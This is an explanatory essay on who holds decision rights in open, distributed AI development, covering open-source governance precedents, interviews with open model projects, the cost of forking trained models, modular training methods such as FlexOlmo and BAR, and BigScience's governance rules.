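# Who decides in open, distributed AI development

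## What there is to decide in an open AI project, and the usual ways of deciding

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Training stores those patterns as weights, often billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep their weights private and make every decision about them internally. Other models, and much of the software and data behind them, come from groups whose members do not all work for one employer, such as volunteers who meet on chat servers, universities that share a grant, and companies that publish their work and invite outsiders to help. It is often hard to tell from outside who decides what in these projects.

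The word "open" covers several practices in AI development. The makers of an open-weight model let anyone download the weights, and may or may not publish the training data and code. The makers of an open-source model, in the strict sense, publish all three. Open development means publishing experiments and decisions while the model is still being made, and letting outsiders take part. None of these practices determines who holds the decision rights, which are the recognised power to settle a given question, such as what to build or which change to accept. A few employees can make every decision in a project that publishes all its files.

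### The decisions at each stage

Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing open models, has described in unusual detail the decisions behind SmolLM3, its small 2025 model with 3 billion weights. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) starts with the goal, and says many training projects fail because someone decided to train a model that nobody needed. A group gets a hundred graphics processors for three months, picks a model size more or less arbitrarily, and half a year later the result sits unused. Hugging Face started the SmolLM series because few strong small models existed and it had just built a good dataset for training one. A choice like this sets the research direction, meaning the goals and questions on which a project spends its people, money and computing time. It also settles many later decisions. Once the team wanted a model that could run on a user's own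 device, a small model of conventional design was the natural choice.

The next decision is which texts to train on, in what proportions and in what order. Intuition is a poor guide here. Scientific papers, for example, can make a small model worse, even though they look like excellent training material. The Hugging Face team therefore relied on ablations, experiments that change one design choice and measure the effect, usually on a small model. The release announcement, *SmolLM3*, describes extensive ablations behind a mixture of web text, mathematics and code whose proportions changed over three stages of training.

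Teams choose the architecture, the model's internal layout, in the same way. They usually start from a design that already works (for SmolLM3, that of Meta's Llama models) and alter it piece by piece, adopting a change only after a test has shown that it helps. Two engineers who disagree about a component can settle the matter by experiment, but somebody has to grant the computing time, and somebody has to decide what counts as helping. By Hugging Face's definition, a change passes if it improves the "target capabilities", or if it brings another benefit, such as speed, without hurting performance beyond acceptable limits. People choose the targets and limits before any experiment runs, and whoever chooses them holds a large part of the design authority, the right to decide on architecture, data, training objective and code.

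Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, uses a very large corpus and involves fewer decisions, but each costs more. Training SmolLM3 on 11.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) took 384 Nvidia H100 processors 24 days, or about 221,000 processor-hours. Someone must start the run, watch it, and decide whether a fault is serious enough to stop it. The SmolLM3 team restarted a run after a trillion tokens. Hugging Face estimates that just two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, given enough computing power.

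Post-training shapes how the model follows instructions, what it refuses, and which of two acceptable answers it prefers. Developers do it with example answers, human ratings and safety filters. Before release they also have to pick a licence and decide how good the model must be. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two technologies that also discusses community control, lists some of the questions at this stage: which benchmarks to run, how far safety testing should go, and what thresholds a model must meet.

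After a model is released, anyone who downloads the weights can train them further and publish a derivative, such as a model for legal work in Thai, without telling the original makers. Whoever does this decides what the derivative will be like, but gains no say in the next version of the original.

### Forms of authority inherited from open-source software

Open-source programmers faced most of these problems decades earlier. Usually, anyone can propose a change to the shared code, called a pull request, and a maintainer, who has the right to accept changes, approves or rejects it. Projects differ in how people become maintainers and in what happens when maintainers disagree.

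Most projects begin with one person who decides everything, because hosting sites give all control to whoever creates the project. Linux still has its founder in charge. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement the familiar default. It compares the first and latest versions of the governance files of 637 projects on GitHub, the largest hosting site, and finds that the files list more roles and more kinds of action over time. The changes mostly add or refine responsibilities. The sample excludes projects that never wrote a governance file, and the files record what people agreed to do, which may differ from what they do.

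The programming language Python has used several of these forms in turn, so its history shows how each works. Until July 2018 its founder, Guido van Rossum, had the last word as "benevolent dictator for life". A single leader can settle disagreements quickly and keep a design coherent, but one person then takes all the anger. Van Rossum resigned after a bitter dispute over PEP 572, a proposal that added a new way of assigning values to names. In his resignation message, quoted in *Transfer of power* (Coghlan, 2018), he wrote that he never again wanted "to have to fight so hard" for a proposal and find that "so many people despise my decisions". His burnout had been building for years, according to *Python post-Guido* (Edge, 2018). He named no successor, and the developers spent the next five months working out who would make decisions.

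Those developers had earned their rank. Under Python's *PEP 13* (2018), the constitution that came out of the crisis, a contributor joins the core team by winning at least two thirds of the votes in a week-long ballot of existing members, unless the steering council vetoes it. Writing documentation or answering users' questions can count as much as code. Members who contribute nothing substantial for two years can lose their active status, and with it their vote. Earned rank puts decisions with people who know the code, and they settle most disagreements by reviewing one another's work. Its weakness is that existing members choose who joins them. The AI software project vLLM also has contributor ranks, and volunteers in open AI projects have risen in comparable ways. For *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*, Ding, Akiki and colleagues (2023) interviewed leaders of three volunteer communities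 and found that people typically came to lead when an existing leader invited them or when they took responsibility for a core piece of work. In two of the three, the host organisation also filled some leadership roles by hiring, which let it decide who could afford to work on the project full time.

When Python's core team can't agree, an elected steering council decides. The council has five members, and the core team elects a new one after each feature release of the language. It can accept or reject any proposal by a majority of those not abstaining, but it is supposed to seek consensus first and to act as a "court of final appeal". Two thirds of voters can remove it. Python (2018) reports that 62 of the 94 developers entitled to vote on this system did so. Committees are slower than a single leader, and an employer can fill one with its staff. Python therefore allows no more than two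 council members to work for the same employer. If three of the top five candidates do, the lowest-placed of them drops out. The rules don't limit how many core team members one company may employ.

Many decisions are made without a vote. In Apache Software Foundation projects, a contributor can announce a change and go ahead if nobody objects within a set time, a practice known as lazy consensus. If someone objects, the matter goes back to discussion. Lazy consensus suits routine work and needs hardly any administration. But people may stay silent because they agree or because they didn't notice the announcement. Where one person does most of the work, lazy consensus turns into single-leader rule, even though nobody chose it.

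A foundation deals with disputes over ownership. Meta started PyTorch, a software library for building and training AI models, and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. Usually the foundation owns the name and the legal entity, member companies pay dues, and a technical committee leaves daily decisions to maintainers. No single member can then take the project for itself or change its terms. But if one member employs most of the people with the skill to maintain the code, its priorities will tend to prevail regardless of the membership agreement.

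Under all these forms, contributors have the right to fork the project, which means copying the code and developing it separately without permission. When the companies behind Terraform and Redis tightened their licences, outside developers continued the older code as OpenTofu and Valkey. Leaders have a reason to listen to contributors who can leave and take the code with them. The threat is weaker with a trained model, because a copy of the weights does not include the data and computing power needed to make them again.

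### What 14 open model projects reported

Few researchers have directly studied how far open model projects follow these patterns. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects for half an hour to an hour each. They searched Hugging Face for text-generating models whose parent model other people had adapted more than 100 times, and kept the 250 with the most downloads in the previous 30 days. They sorted these by the type of organisation behind them and ranked them by downloads and by the amount of discussion on their pages. This procedure produced no community-driven projects. The researchers knew that such projects existed, so they added them by hand, along with others. Eleven of the 17 interviewees came from these additions.

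From the interviews they derived five organisational models, which differ mainly in where the last word lies.

| Organisational model | Who has the last word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One company | The company, through its employees and contractors | Llama, SmolLM |
| One research institute | The institute, with partners and donors exerting influence | SEA-LION (AI Singapore) |
| Several institutions together | The partners, as their joint agreement divides the work | OpenGPT-X |
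| Volunteers with a non-profit sponsor | A core group that the non-profit employs or that stands close to it | Bielik, Aya |
| Volunteers with a company sponsor | Working groups decide much, but the company has great influence and sometimes the final say | BigScience |

Llama and SmolLM show how much projects under the company model can vary. Meta developed Llama with little outside collaboration before release and kept some control afterwards through a licence that required published derivatives to keep the Llama name in their titles and users above a certain size to get special permission. A developer at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, told the researchers about being unable even to apply for access from mainland China. Hugging Face has shared far more about SmolLM, including datasets, training software and a long account of its own mistakes. It also gave several startups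 a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, and asked for their opinions before its own team finished the model. Outsiders learned much more about SmolLM than about Llama, but they had about as little power over either before release.

Aya is harder to classify. Cohere for AI, the non-profit arm of the Canadian company Cohere, attracted more than 3,000 contributors to build a model covering 101 languages. They collected and checked text in languages that commercial models had neglected, and chose for themselves how much to do and whether to lead. Staff supplied the structure and deadlines, and held some meetings four times to suit different time zones. Volunteers had real authority over the data for their own languages, but Cohere for AI chose the existing Google model on which the first Aya model was built. Community members later built a version that handles images, called Maya,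 without the core team's active involvement. Linåker and colleagues list Aya as non-profit-sponsored in their results and as company-sponsored in their discussion, which is understandable given that its non-profit sponsor belongs to a company.

Bielik, a family of Polish models from the SpeakLeash Foundation, has a similar division. Its chat server has about 100 active members and 3,500 quieter ones. The community has built data-collection tools and given over 60,000 answers to surveys on toxic language, but the founders make the critical decisions about training. Their representative in the interviews defended this by saying that few people in Poland have the expertise and that involving 300 people in a training run would be very inefficient. Across the sample, outsiders were least involved in pretraining and post-training and most involved after release, so the same project could look closed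 one month and open the next.

All this evidence comes from what developers said about their own projects. The researchers did not separately interview ordinary contributors or users, though many interviewees also contributed to other people's projects. They chose the cases deliberately, so the five models cannot show how common each arrangement is, and the sample favours well-known, successful projects. One of the four researchers works at Hugging Face, whose projects are among the cases. People who speak for an open project also have a reason to play up the community's role. Statements that go against that interest, like the SpeakLeash account of who runs the training, therefore deserve more trust than the Cohere for AI interviewee's description of its projects as built "by the community for the community". Safety hardly came up in the interviews, which the researchers call striking.

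### Access without a vote

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) tries to separate openness from authority. It builds on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won a Nobel prize in economics for studying how villages and fishing communities manage shared pastures, water and fish. Ostrom distinguished a resource that anyone may use without rules from a commons, where a defined community makes the rules and can change them. Garrido-Merchán likewise calls a model, dataset or computing cluster commons-governed only if a defined community collectively holds the decision rights over it. The paper's taxonomy crosses five kinds of resource (data, computing power, models, shared knowledge and evaluation, energy) with eight governance functions that Ostrom found in long-lived commons, such as monitoring, settling conflicts, and letting most of the people affected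 by a rule take part in changing it.

On this scheme, an open-weight release sits partway along a scale. At one end, users can only send questions to a model on the company's own servers. Further along, approved users may download the weights, then anyone may, and then anyone may also get enough information about the training data to study and modify the system properly. At all these stages, people outside the developer can choose whether to use the model but have no say in the developer's decisions. At the far end, users also share control over the data, computing power and documentation that produced the model.

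People can also share authority over a project without making it open. An Indigenous community may restrict who uses recordings of its language and still govern them collectively. Hospitals can train a model together without pooling patient records or publishing the result. Each hospital computes on its own data and sends only updates to the shared weights. According to Garrido-Merchán, whether such hospitals share authority depends on whether they set the training objective together or join a scheme that a coordinator has designed.

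The concept is more reliable than the ratings that come with it. Garrido-Merchán scored institutions from published literature and describes the resulting chart as a map and not a measurement. BLOOM, the model from the BigScience workshop, is rated strong for collective choice, yet Linåker and colleagues report that its host company kept the final say. A project with many working groups can easily appear to share authority when nobody asks who settled the disputes.

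It is not obvious that every decision should go to a vote. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* treats the choice of training data as a good candidate for community input, because it involves trade-offs between values that later show up in the model's behaviour. It considers details such as the number of layers technical and poorly suited to community governance, but grants that choices made at the same stage also affect a model's values and biases. Technical decisions are difficult to separate from decisions about values in practice. The tokeniser, which cuts text into pieces, is a highly technical component, but it helps determine which languages a model handles well. When AI Singapore was choosing a base for its Southeast Asian models, an interviewee told Linåker and colleagues, Google's Gemma suited the region's languages better, partly because of its tokeniser, while Llama worked with more of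 the existing tools. The institute used both.

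## Why a trained model cannot be changed the way code can

The ways open-source programmers share authority all depend on being able to change parts of the code separately. A maintainer can accept one change and reject another, different people can maintain different files, and a group that leaves can continue from the existing code. By default, the parts of a trained model can't be changed separately, so each of these rights is less useful.

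### The same mistake in code and in weights

Suppose an accounting program reads 3/4/2027 as 4 March, while its users in India mean 3 April. A contributor finds the function that reads dates, edits a few lines and opens a pull request. The maintainer sees the old lines beside the new ones and can work out what the new ones will do. Automated tests run in minutes and show whether the edit has broken something else. If another contributor has changed the layout of invoices in the meantime, Git, the software most programmers use to track versions, combines the two changes automatically because they touch different lines. If the new date code turns out to be wrong, one command removes it and keeps the change to the invoices.

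Now suppose a language model makes the same mistake. Nobody wrote a rule about dates into it, so there is no line to correct. A contributor can collect a few thousand examples of day-first dates and train the model further on them. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the error in the model's output and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. Raffel (2023) points out in *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software* that each step normally changes all the weights. The contributor therefore sends the maintainer a file in which almost every one of several billion weights has changed slightly. The maintainer can see that the file differs from the old one, but can't tell from the comparison how the model will now behave.

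The effects also spread well beyond dates. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) took a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, and trained it further on mathematics examples alone. Its mathematics score rose from 23.6 to 33.6 out of 100, but its conversation score fell from 48.9 to 15.7 and its safety score fell by eight points. Mixing in general examples avoided most of the damage. Anyone who wants to change one behaviour therefore also has to choose training material to preserve the others, and that choice affects every user of the model.

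Two contributors who each train their own copy of a model will both change the same numbers, so Git has no separate lines to combine. A project can undo a change by returning to an earlier checkpoint, but it then loses everything trained into the model since. To remove one contribution from the middle, it would have to repeat the later training without it. Repeating training used to be unreliable too. *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Crisis* (Warden, 2018) described a startup where the person who had built a model sometimes could not train it again with similar results. Much of the problem was poor record-keeping, which a disciplined project can fix, but it still has to pay for the second training run.

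### Experiments in place of review

A model's designers choose its data, architecture, computing budget and objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve, which in pretraining is usually the accuracy of predicting the next token). The weights result from these choices. Reviewers can therefore examine the choices before training or the model's behaviour afterwards, but little in between.

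Before training a model, developers use ablations to judge design choices, much as they read code to judge a change to it. BigScience used ablations to choose the design of BLOOM, and closed laboratories rely on them too. Microsoft AI (2026) requires every decision behind its MAI-Thinking-1 model to be testable through ablations, evaluations and "ladders", which are series of models of increasing size that show whether an advantage holds as the model grows.

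Any volunteer can read a code patch in an evening and point to the faulty line, and the maintainer can check the objection for free. An objection to a mixture of training texts carries little weight until someone has trained at least two small models, one with the mixture and one without. A contributor without computing time has to persuade someone else to run that test, so whoever allocates computing time decides which objections get tested.

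Small experiments can at least use much less computing than the run they inform. Marin, an open project that plans its experiments in public, published a forecast of the final loss (the average prediction error) of a run of 10²³ operations before the run began. According to *About Delphi*, a page on the resulting models by the hosting company FriendliAI, the forecast was within 0.2% and needed 300 times less computing than the run. Evidence of this kind is affordable for groups that could never pay for a large run. But a low loss does not mean that the model will refuse the right requests or write decent Thai.

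Testing a trained model is also difficult. A software test compares the program's output with a known correct answer. Raffel, drawing on the software researcher Christian Kästner, notes that testers must instead judge whether a model is acceptable, which a maintainer can't do without first specifying what the model is for. If two contributors disagree about its purpose, each can produce a version that passes their own tests.

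Early choices also constrain later contributors more than they do in software. Programmers have replaced large parts of old programs one at a time while people went on using them. In a model, each learned number is useful only in combination with the others, and only with the architecture and tokeniser used in training. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard practice for choosing training data as a one-time decision about which sources to include, with limited ability to remove their effect later. By the time outsiders can try the model, its makers have spent most of the budget on choices that the outsiders might have opposed.

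A team can revise a basic choice about a model partway through training, but only the person running the training, with access to the checkpoints and processors, can make the change. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how a single researcher kept Marin's 32-billion-parameter model in training all summer and switched its architecture partway through. The finished model was the best open-source base model at its release. An outside contributor can propose such a switch in a pull request but can't carry it out.

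### What a fork costs

Engineers estimate the computing needed to train a model with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. To process a token, the model does two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight.

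One large Marin run trained a model with 23 billion active weights on 18.75 trillion tokens, so C is 6 × 23 billion × 18.75 trillion, or about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) tested the formula on such models and reported that it stays accurate if N counts only the active weights. The factor of 6 is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives a typical range of 5 to 8, which would put the Marin run between 2.2 and 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. For comparison, *ÜberWeb* (2026) estimates 1.9 × 10²³ operations for SmolLM3 and 1.7 × 10²⁴ for Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

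People who dislike some feature of the Marin model may want their own version. If 100 million tokens of further training are enough, they need 1/187,500 of the computing used in the original run, because the number of weights is the same and only the number of tokens changes. The processor-hours below assume the speed of Hugging Face's H100 processors when it trained SmolLM3, about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations an hour, though a mixture of experts may well run less efficiently.

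| What the dissenters do | Tokens | Operations | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the model's behaviour | 100 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 15 |
| Train it in a new field | 50 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 7,600 |
| Make the base model again | 18.75 trillion | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 million |

A server with eight processors would finish the first job in about two hours. A university department might be able to afford the second. The third would take about ten months on the 384 processors that trained SmolLM3 in 24 days.

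Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, takes more compute per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds one pass through the model to generate the attempts and another for a reference copy to assess them, which raises the six in the formula to about ten. Remaking the model would still take more than 100,000 times as much compute as altering it with the same 100 million tokens.

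The formula leaves out ablations, failed runs, salaries and the work of assembling a corpus. How much the original makers published makes a real difference to this extra work. Dissenters can reuse an open-source model's data and training code and work only on the part they want to change, whereas with an open-weight model they must first gather trillions of tokens themselves. Neither kind of release reduces the 2.8 million processor-hours. So almost anyone can make a derivative model, but very few people can take the base design in a different direction.

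### Whether the threat to leave restrains anyone

In open-source software, the possibility of a fork gives leaders a reason to listen, as the companies behind Terraform and Redis discovered. In *Open (for Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West dispute the assumption, which advocates of open models often make, that this works for AI as well. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), they write that AI systems "don't operate like traditional software" and depend on costly resources that a few large technology companies hold. They grant that the most open systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend them, but building a comparable system from scratch, or running one for millions of users, still takes the computing power, data and labour of a very large company. They argue that openness alone does not disperse power and can add to the power of a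 company whose model everyone else builds on.

That last possibility was part of Meta's plan for Llama. Linåker and colleagues quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that the more people use the model, the more "the flywheel will spin" to improve it. By this reasoning, outsiders' derivatives help the company that trains the next base model.

Later work mostly supports the argument about resources. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites research in which closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, although open ones cost about a sixth as much to deploy. It concludes that computing power, data and expertise create hierarchies among open developers too. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) adds that whoever can afford to train base models also influences which problems the rest of the field works on and which values the models carry.

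On the opposing side, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that open weights expand the set of people with meaningful influence over how AI is developed, evaluated and governed. This is plainly right for evaluation, since anyone with the weights can test a model without asking its maker. It is also right for the development of derivatives, but outsiders influence the next base model only if its makers choose to listen. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) promises users "greater control over the technology they rely on". A hospital does have that control over a model it runs on its own machines, since it keeps the model even if the supplier withdraws it.

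The backers of such statements have their own reasons for making them. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia, which sells the processors, gains when many organisations train models and none is strong enough to design its own chips, and that Hugging Face's business is hosting what others share. Artzi still thinks a variety of models could reduce the concentration of power. The backers' interests don't make their argument wrong, but letters like these are weak evidence that power has spread.

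Better evidence comes from competition. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that since 2023 the number of open-weight models, and of organisations making them, has grown faster than the closed equivalents. In one marketplace, the balance between open and closed models shifts with their relative prices and abilities, which suggests that customers switch between them. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) argues that openness can strengthen the lead of the largest firms, but that others also benefit from the rivalry among those firms and may learn enough to catch up in the longer term.

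This puts pressure on developers, but the pressure comes from users switching models rather than forking them. Switching means picking another finished model from those that well-funded organisations have decided to train, while forking means keeping the parts one likes and changing the rest. Earlier research reviewed by Linåker and colleagues found that Hugging Face users engage intensely with a new model but soon leave for a newer one, and that 1% of the models account for 99% of the downloads. Software communities, by contrast, tend to form round one stable project and stay. The rapid turnover among model users leaves few people to maintain a rival version of a model.

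The threat of a fork therefore restrains leaders on some matters and hardly at all on others. A developer that makes its model refuse too much, or neglects Polish in fine-tuning, can expect somebody to release a derivative within days. It has little to fear if it leaves Polish out of the tokeniser and the pretraining corpus, because correcting that properly means repeating the expensive pretraining. Only the people who control the computing time can make a credible threat over research direction. If a supercomputing centre moved its allocation from a project's leaders to a dissenting faction, the faction would have a true fork, especially if the data and code were public.

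### Early attempts to divide a model

In 2023, Raffel proposed building models that don't come as a single block. Raffel complained that pretrained models were hardly ever updated after release and that people used them unchanged until something better appeared. Python would lack many of its everyday features if its developers had frozen it after the first version, and Raffel wanted a large community to keep improving a model in the same way. Contributors would need updates small enough to send around, such as adapters, which are small trainable networks added to a model whose other weights stay fixed. Projects would need ways to merge updates, affordable tests and meaningful version numbers. A "patch" release, for example, would change only some weights and guarantee no significant loss of performance on the tasks the model supports. A contributor could then choose a weakness and train a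 fix alone, while maintainers would still control the architecture and the list of supported tasks and could refuse contributions. The article is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

*Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and others, 2023) provides one of the missing tools. It extends Git to treat a model as a collection of parameter groups, the separate tables of numbers inside each layer, whereas existing tools treated it as one enormous file. It stores only the groups that have changed and can list which groups differ between two versions. If two people have changed the same group, users can keep either person's numbers, go back to the common ancestor, or average the two. Contributors can train whatever they like on their own branch, but they work within an architecture they were given, and whoever controls the main branch chooses among these merge options.

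Kandpal and colleagues tested Git-Theta on a language model with 3 billion weights and a history of six changes. It needed 41.5 gigabytes, against 57.0 for Git LFS, the usual extension for large files. It was also slower, taking over 14 minutes to add the first version, compared with two and a half for Git LFS. Most of the saving came from two small changes, each of which took up 11.4 gigabytes in Git LFS. In Git-Theta, one that used a compact form of update took up 0.27 gigabytes, and another that deleted unused vocabulary entries took up almost nothing. Changes to the whole model saved much less. Merging two branches by averaging improved the model on one of the tasks. Git-Theta lists which groups of weights changed, but a reviewer can't tell from the list how the changes affect the model. Kandpal and colleagues concede that a complete check would mean testing the model on every possible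 kind of input, so maintainers still have to use their own judgement.

How well averaging separately trained copies of a model works depends on how far their weights have diverged. Contributors start from the same weights, train on data they choose, and send the results to a coordinator, who chose the starting weights and decides how much each copy counts. Shi and colleagues averaged models trained on separate subjects and got a mean score of 39.6 over a range of tests, barely better than the starting model's 36.9. In 2026 experiments by Morrison and colleagues, averaging after ordinary post-training raised a score from 31.3 to 36.9. When the copies had first gone through mid-training, a stage of further training on large specialised corpora, the averaged model scored 6.5 and was close to useless. Averaging therefore works for small adjustments but fails for the ambitious changes that might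 give a contributor real influence.

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat took a different approach with InstructLab, launched in 2024, in which contributors send text instead of weights. Someone who wants the model to learn a skill or a body of facts writes a few example questions and answers, adds a source document if the subject is factual, and opens a pull request to a shared collection. Reviewers can read the examples as they would read code, and accept or refuse them. A larger "teacher" model then produces many more examples of the same type, and the project's operators train the model on everything together. The contributor decides which gap to fill and what a good answer looks like, while the operators choose the base model, the teacher and the training recipe, and decide when to retrain. IBM's researchers reported in 2024 that models trained by the underlying method matched, on several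 benchmarks, models trained on human-written examples or on text from OpenAI's GPT-4. They did not measure how much outsiders' contributions improved a model. Even though reviewers can read each contribution, an accepted file can still have side effects on the model that no reviewer foresaw.

### Experts with separate owners

Most current work uses the mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary language model, each layer has an attention part, which relates the tokens to one another, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a mixture of experts, each layer has several feed-forward networks and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Engineers adopted the design to reduce computation, but it also gives a model parts that different people could own.

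FlexOlmo, which Ai2 published in July 2025, lets organisations contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Ai2 first trains a public model on public text. Each data owner downloads it and builds a version with two experts, both copies of the public one. The owner freezes the first expert and the attention layers, then trains the second expert on private data, along with a router entry that indicates which tokens that expert should handle. The owner sends back the new expert and its router entry but keeps the data. Ai2 then combines all the experts into one model. The experts work together because each owner trained against the same frozen public model. When Shi and colleagues left out this step, the combined model's score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

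An owner decides which data to use, how to clean it, when to train, and whether to apply mathematical privacy protection. The owner can also withdraw later, which ordinary training does not allow. The coordinator deletes the expert trained on the owner's data, which removes that data's influence from the model. In a test with news articles, deletion made the model worse at writing news and barely affected anything else. Owners do not control the public model, its tokeniser, the attention layers or the size of an expert. Withdrawal also does not change copies of the combined model that people have already downloaded.

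With four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8 on average, against 36.9 for the public model alone. With eight, on a wider set of tests, it scored 52.4 against 42.4. These are relative gains of about 30% and 24%, so the 41% in the paper's abstract looks too high. A single model trained on all the four-expert version's data at once, with twice the compute, scored 51.5, so keeping the data apart lowered the score by roughly 3.7 points. With equal compute, the joint model scored 46.3, slightly below FlexOlmo.

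A model's weights can leak a small amount of private training text. In an attack on the mathematics data, Shi and colleagues recovered 0.7% of the sampled documents from the combined model, compared with 0.1% from a model that had not been trained on them. A hospital might find even 0.7% too much without privacy protection.

Ai2's own researchers acted as the data owners in these experiments, using news, Reddit posts, academic papers and similar material to simulate closed collections. They showed that separate training works technically, but they did not have to decide what happens when a newspaper wants a larger expert than the others, or when two hospitals object to a third.

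FlexOlmo's recipe covers pretraining, and in April 2026 Ai2 published BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route) for post-training. Morrison and colleagues found that experts could not learn new behaviour properly while the shared layers stayed frozen. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen and 46.4 once training could change the layers that read and produce tokens. BAR therefore unfreezes more of the shared weights as training proceeds, and all of them can change during reinforcement learning. Afterwards the coordinator averages the versions of the shared layers and trains a new router on 5% of the example data.

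A team working under BAR can choose its own data and training stages and replace its expert without waiting for other teams. When the researchers replaced an old programming expert with a newer one, the combined model's programming score rose by 16.5 points and its conversation score by 1.9, while its other scores changed by half a point or less. The coordinator keeps the original model as a fixed "anchor", and upgrading it means every team must retrain its expert. The teams are also less separate than in FlexOlmo, because the averaged layers contain a little of every team's changes.

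BAR, which combined separately trained experts for mathematics, programming, tool use and safety, scored 49.1 overall. Repeating the post-training for all subjects together gave 47.8, and repeating the mid-training as well gave 50.5. The full repetition was much better at programming, scoring 59.6 against BAR's 49.9. Separate training also failed to preserve the original model's conversation score, which fell from 48.9 to 38.7 in the combined model. Without the safety expert, the model scored 74.9 on safety tests instead of 94.0, and anyone who downloads the parts could deliberately leave that expert out.

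Both methods require someone to set the boundaries between experts in advance. Ai2's *EMO*, released in May 2026, removes this requirement because the specialities emerge during pretraining. Users can run a task with 12.5% of the experts and keep nearly full performance. This helps people with small computers, but it does less to share authority over the model, because one party trains the whole model and no expert corresponds to a contributor.

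The idea has spread beyond Ai2, where it started. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark and the language company Ordbogen, working within the Danish Foundation Models project, found FlexOlmo's full-size experts too large for their partners' machines. They replaced most of the experts with compact adapters, and their best version outperformed a FlexOlmo-style model while using less than a third as many weights, according to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026). Ai2 neither funded nor took part in the research. The Danish group could redesign the experts without anyone's permission because Ai2 had published the method and the change took few resources to test. The group's larger aim is for national projects to train on their own corpora and then combine the results, which requires them to agree on a common base model first.

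## BigScience and BigCode: a thousand volunteers and a host company

BigScience was an online research workshop that ran for about a year from May 2021 and produced BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. More than a thousand people signed up, most as volunteers, and Hugging Face hosted the workshop. The organisers knew of no earlier machine learning collaboration on that scale. They wrote down their rules at the start and their regrets at the end, so readers can compare people's formal authority with the authority they had in practice.

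### A request for computing time

In late 2020 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, started talking to Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS about what the supercomputer Jean Zay could do for AI research. GENCI and IDRIS are the French public bodies that build and run the machine, which had close to 2,700 graphics processors. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) reports that the talks quickly settled on training a language model with around 100 billion weights. Companies were training such models in private, without oversight from other researchers or from the people most likely to be harmed. The project took shape in January 2021 as a request for a large amount of time on Jean Zay, and the request named openness, inclusion and responsibility as its guiding values.

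So the founders had settled several large questions before most volunteers arrived. The project would train one large language model, about the size of leading companies' recent models, and release it to researchers. It would use a public computer and follow the rules for its use. The corpus had to be ready when the computing centre made the processors available. A well-known paper had just warned against treating ever larger models as the main route to progress. Volunteers who shared that worry could study bias or carbon emissions inside the project, but the decision to train a very large model had already been made.

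The founders tried to bring in other people before the remaining plans were settled. They looked for partners among grassroots groups, national libraries, universities and internet rights organisations, and chose them partly for geographical spread. An interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that the founders sent 200 to 300 personal invitations before opening registration to everyone.

### The rules on paper

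BigScience's published rules divided its steering committee into two parts with very different powers. One, the scientific steering committee, consisted of everyone who had joined the collaboration, about 260 people when the rules were written. It could propose directions and members and comment on anything, but its advice was non-binding.

The second part, the public infrastructure steering committee, represented the bodies with a stake in Jean Zay. By a two-thirds vote, it could veto decisions about how the project used the machine and what data passed through it. Its task was to keep the project within the rules for a public resource and from harming the machine's other users. Akiki and colleagues don't mention any use of the veto in their account of the project. Since everyone knew who controlled the processors, the veto could still have influenced what people proposed.

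Working groups did most of the work and together formed the organisation committee. Any participant could propose a new group, and the initial 10 grew to 30. They covered topics including the model's architecture, its tokeniser, the training data, evaluation, law, privacy and carbon emissions. Each group had one or more chairs, who ran the discussion and organised decisions. If nobody else took part, a chair had to do the minimum work alone. For the data groups, that minimum was gathering text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

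People generally became chairs by adding their own names to a shared document. Existing chairs had a say in adding others, and the workshop's organising group settled choices between candidates by vote. But BigScience's guide for working groups also allowed the organisers, "Thomas Wolf in particular", to turn down a prospective chair or ask one to step down for doing too little. Wolf was also the project's general chair. The guide included a warning that candidates should expect "a certain degree of arbitrariness", with an apology in advance, and gave the project's practical success priority over anyone's wish to lead part of it.

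BigScience also set conditions for joining. The guide invited professional researchers from universities and companies, and people with professional knowledge of the social questions. It told beginners that BigScience was not a good place to learn about AI or find a mentor, and offered them a mailing list about public events instead.

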